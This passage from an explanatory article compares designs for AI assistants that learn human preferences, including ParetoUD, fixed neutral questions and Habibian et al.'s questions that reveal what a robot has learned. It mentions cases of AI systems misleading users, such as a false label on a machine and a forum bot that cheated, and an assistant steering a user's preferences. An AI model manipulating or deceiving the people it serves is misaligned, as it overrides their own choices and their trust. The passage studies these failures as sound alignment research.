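EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

ParetoUD allows only influence that every self accepts, with each self judging a policy by its expected value. Policies that pass this test are called unambiguously desirable (UD). Among them, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another. In both the conspiracy-theory and personal-trainer examples, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice.

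The holiday example suggests that how much ParetoUD restricts the assistant depends on what would happen if the assistant did nothing. If the mountain-lover would otherwise book a mountain trip, the assistant can't send them to the sea, because their original self would lose 6. It could still book a mountain village by the coast that was worth 7 to both selves.

If the person would otherwise have no holiday, inaction is worth 0 to both selves and any trip passes. The assistant may then show the photograph and book the sea, which is worth 10 to the sea-lover and leaves the mountain-lover no worse off than having no holiday. No other option is better for one self without being worse for the other, so the rule permits the influence that the designer wanted to prevent.

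The rule can also forbid useful questions when the assistant doesn't know what people want. Suppose the assistant would send everyone to the sea if it asked nothing, so sea-lovers would get 10 and mountain-lovers 0. If it asks the neutral question and follows the answers, sea-lovers get 8 and mountain-lovers get 4.8. The average rises from 5 to 6.4, but sea-lovers lose 2, so the rule forbids the assistant from acting on the answers.

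Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in real use.

### Limits on the questions and the channel

A designer can also keep the objective and change what the assistant can say. Free two-way communication removes one incentive to mislead, since an assistant that can easily ask whether someone prefers GPUs doesn't need to put a false label on a machine. But an assistant that can say anything can also persuade people, or cheat as Armstrong's forum bot did.

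A fixed list of neutral questions would exclude both the leading question and the photograph, whatever the holiday assistant's objective. It would also exclude the slanted question that was worth 1.8 when some people answered carelessly, leaving the assistant with 1.4. A boot-shop assistant limited to such a list couldn't explain what lug depth is.

Another approach is to choose questions that show people what the system has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that puts away dishes and asks people to choose between pairs of movements. It already knows to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them. To learn as much as possible, it might offer a low movement that stacks them and a high one that doesn't. People who see this pair will think the robot still doesn't know about stacking.

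Their robot chooses the question that maximises

I(θ; Y | q) + λ b_H(z*)

The first term is the information gain from the answer. In the second, z* is the correct summary of what the robot has learned and how unsure it is about each feature, and b_H(z*) is the probability the person assigns to that summary. To estimate this probability, the robot assumes that people expect its questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned and to vary only in the features it is unsure about. The number λ sets how much revealing the summary matters. In the example, the robot shows a low movement and one that starts high, and both stack the dishes.

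A robot that chose questions only to reveal its knowledge might show two movements with the same average height, which would make the answer uninformative. In simulations with 100 users, such a robot learned no faster than one that asked questions at random. A robot that chose questions only to gain information revealed no more of its knowledge than the random one. A method that combined both goals did about as well on each measure as the method designed for that measure alone.

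Habibian and colleagues tested the idea in several user studies. In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot ask questions designed to reveal what it knew, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001). In person, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions per task with each method. These participants found the combined method's questions easier, more revealing and better focused than the information-only ones (p < 0.01 for each), but saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned.

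Ten other people took part in a follow-up. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. With the combined method, participants recognised both this gap and what the robot had learned. With information-only questions, they were unsure about everything. In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it typically was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six with the combined method, but answered all twelve information-only questions. One participant changed their preferences several times, so the researchers couldn't say when the robot was ready in that case.

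The second term rewards the robot for influencing what people believe, but only towards a true belief about what it has learned. For example, if a travel assistant has heard "sea" and next asks about beach hotels, a mountain-lover whom it has misunderstood may object. If half of all misunderstood customers objected, the expected payoff would rise from 6.4 to 7.2. But the same question could make a mountain-lover think that only beach holidays are available. The method assumes a fixed θ, and the studies didn't test whether questions that reveal the robot's guess make people more likely to agree with it.

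### The designs compared

| Design | Influence it gives no reason for | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hidden θ with an accurate response model | Steering the answer towards an easier goal; changing the preference | The designer knows how each question affects answers, and answers have no other effects | May press too hard for information; a wrong model makes it ignore people |
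| Counterfactual learning | Steering the answer; changing the preference | A sound default policy, and good predictions of what people would have said | Copies the default's errors; may ignore changes of mind that people welcome |
| Current reward function, ignoring future changes | Changing its own goal by steering the answer | The stored reward function has no other effect on the world | No reason to ask questions |
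| Path-specific objective | Changing the preference | Side effects on preferences are harmless, and the designer can model the default | No reason to avoid side effects; may misread answers |
| Initial reward | Making the person easier to please | The starting preference is the right one | May prevent change, or leave the person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Making the person easier to please | Preferences develop acceptably without the AI | Can override what the person wants now |
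| Constrained real-time reward | Altering the overall chances of preference changes | The designer can predict those changes exactly | Often allows only inaction; can still choose who changes |
| ParetoUD | Anything that leaves one possible self worse off than inaction | The designer knows all the selves and what inaction leads to | Can forbid useful questions, or allow conversion if inaction is bad enough |
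| Free two-way communication | Misrepresenting options to learn a preference | Messages are cheap and people understand them | Gives the assistant more ways to persuade |
| Fixed list of neutral questions | Any influence that needs other messages | The designer can recognise a neutral question | Less information; can't explain anything |
| Informative and revealing questions | Leaving people with a false idea of what it has learned | People interpret questions as the model predicts | Doesn't prevent changes to the preference |
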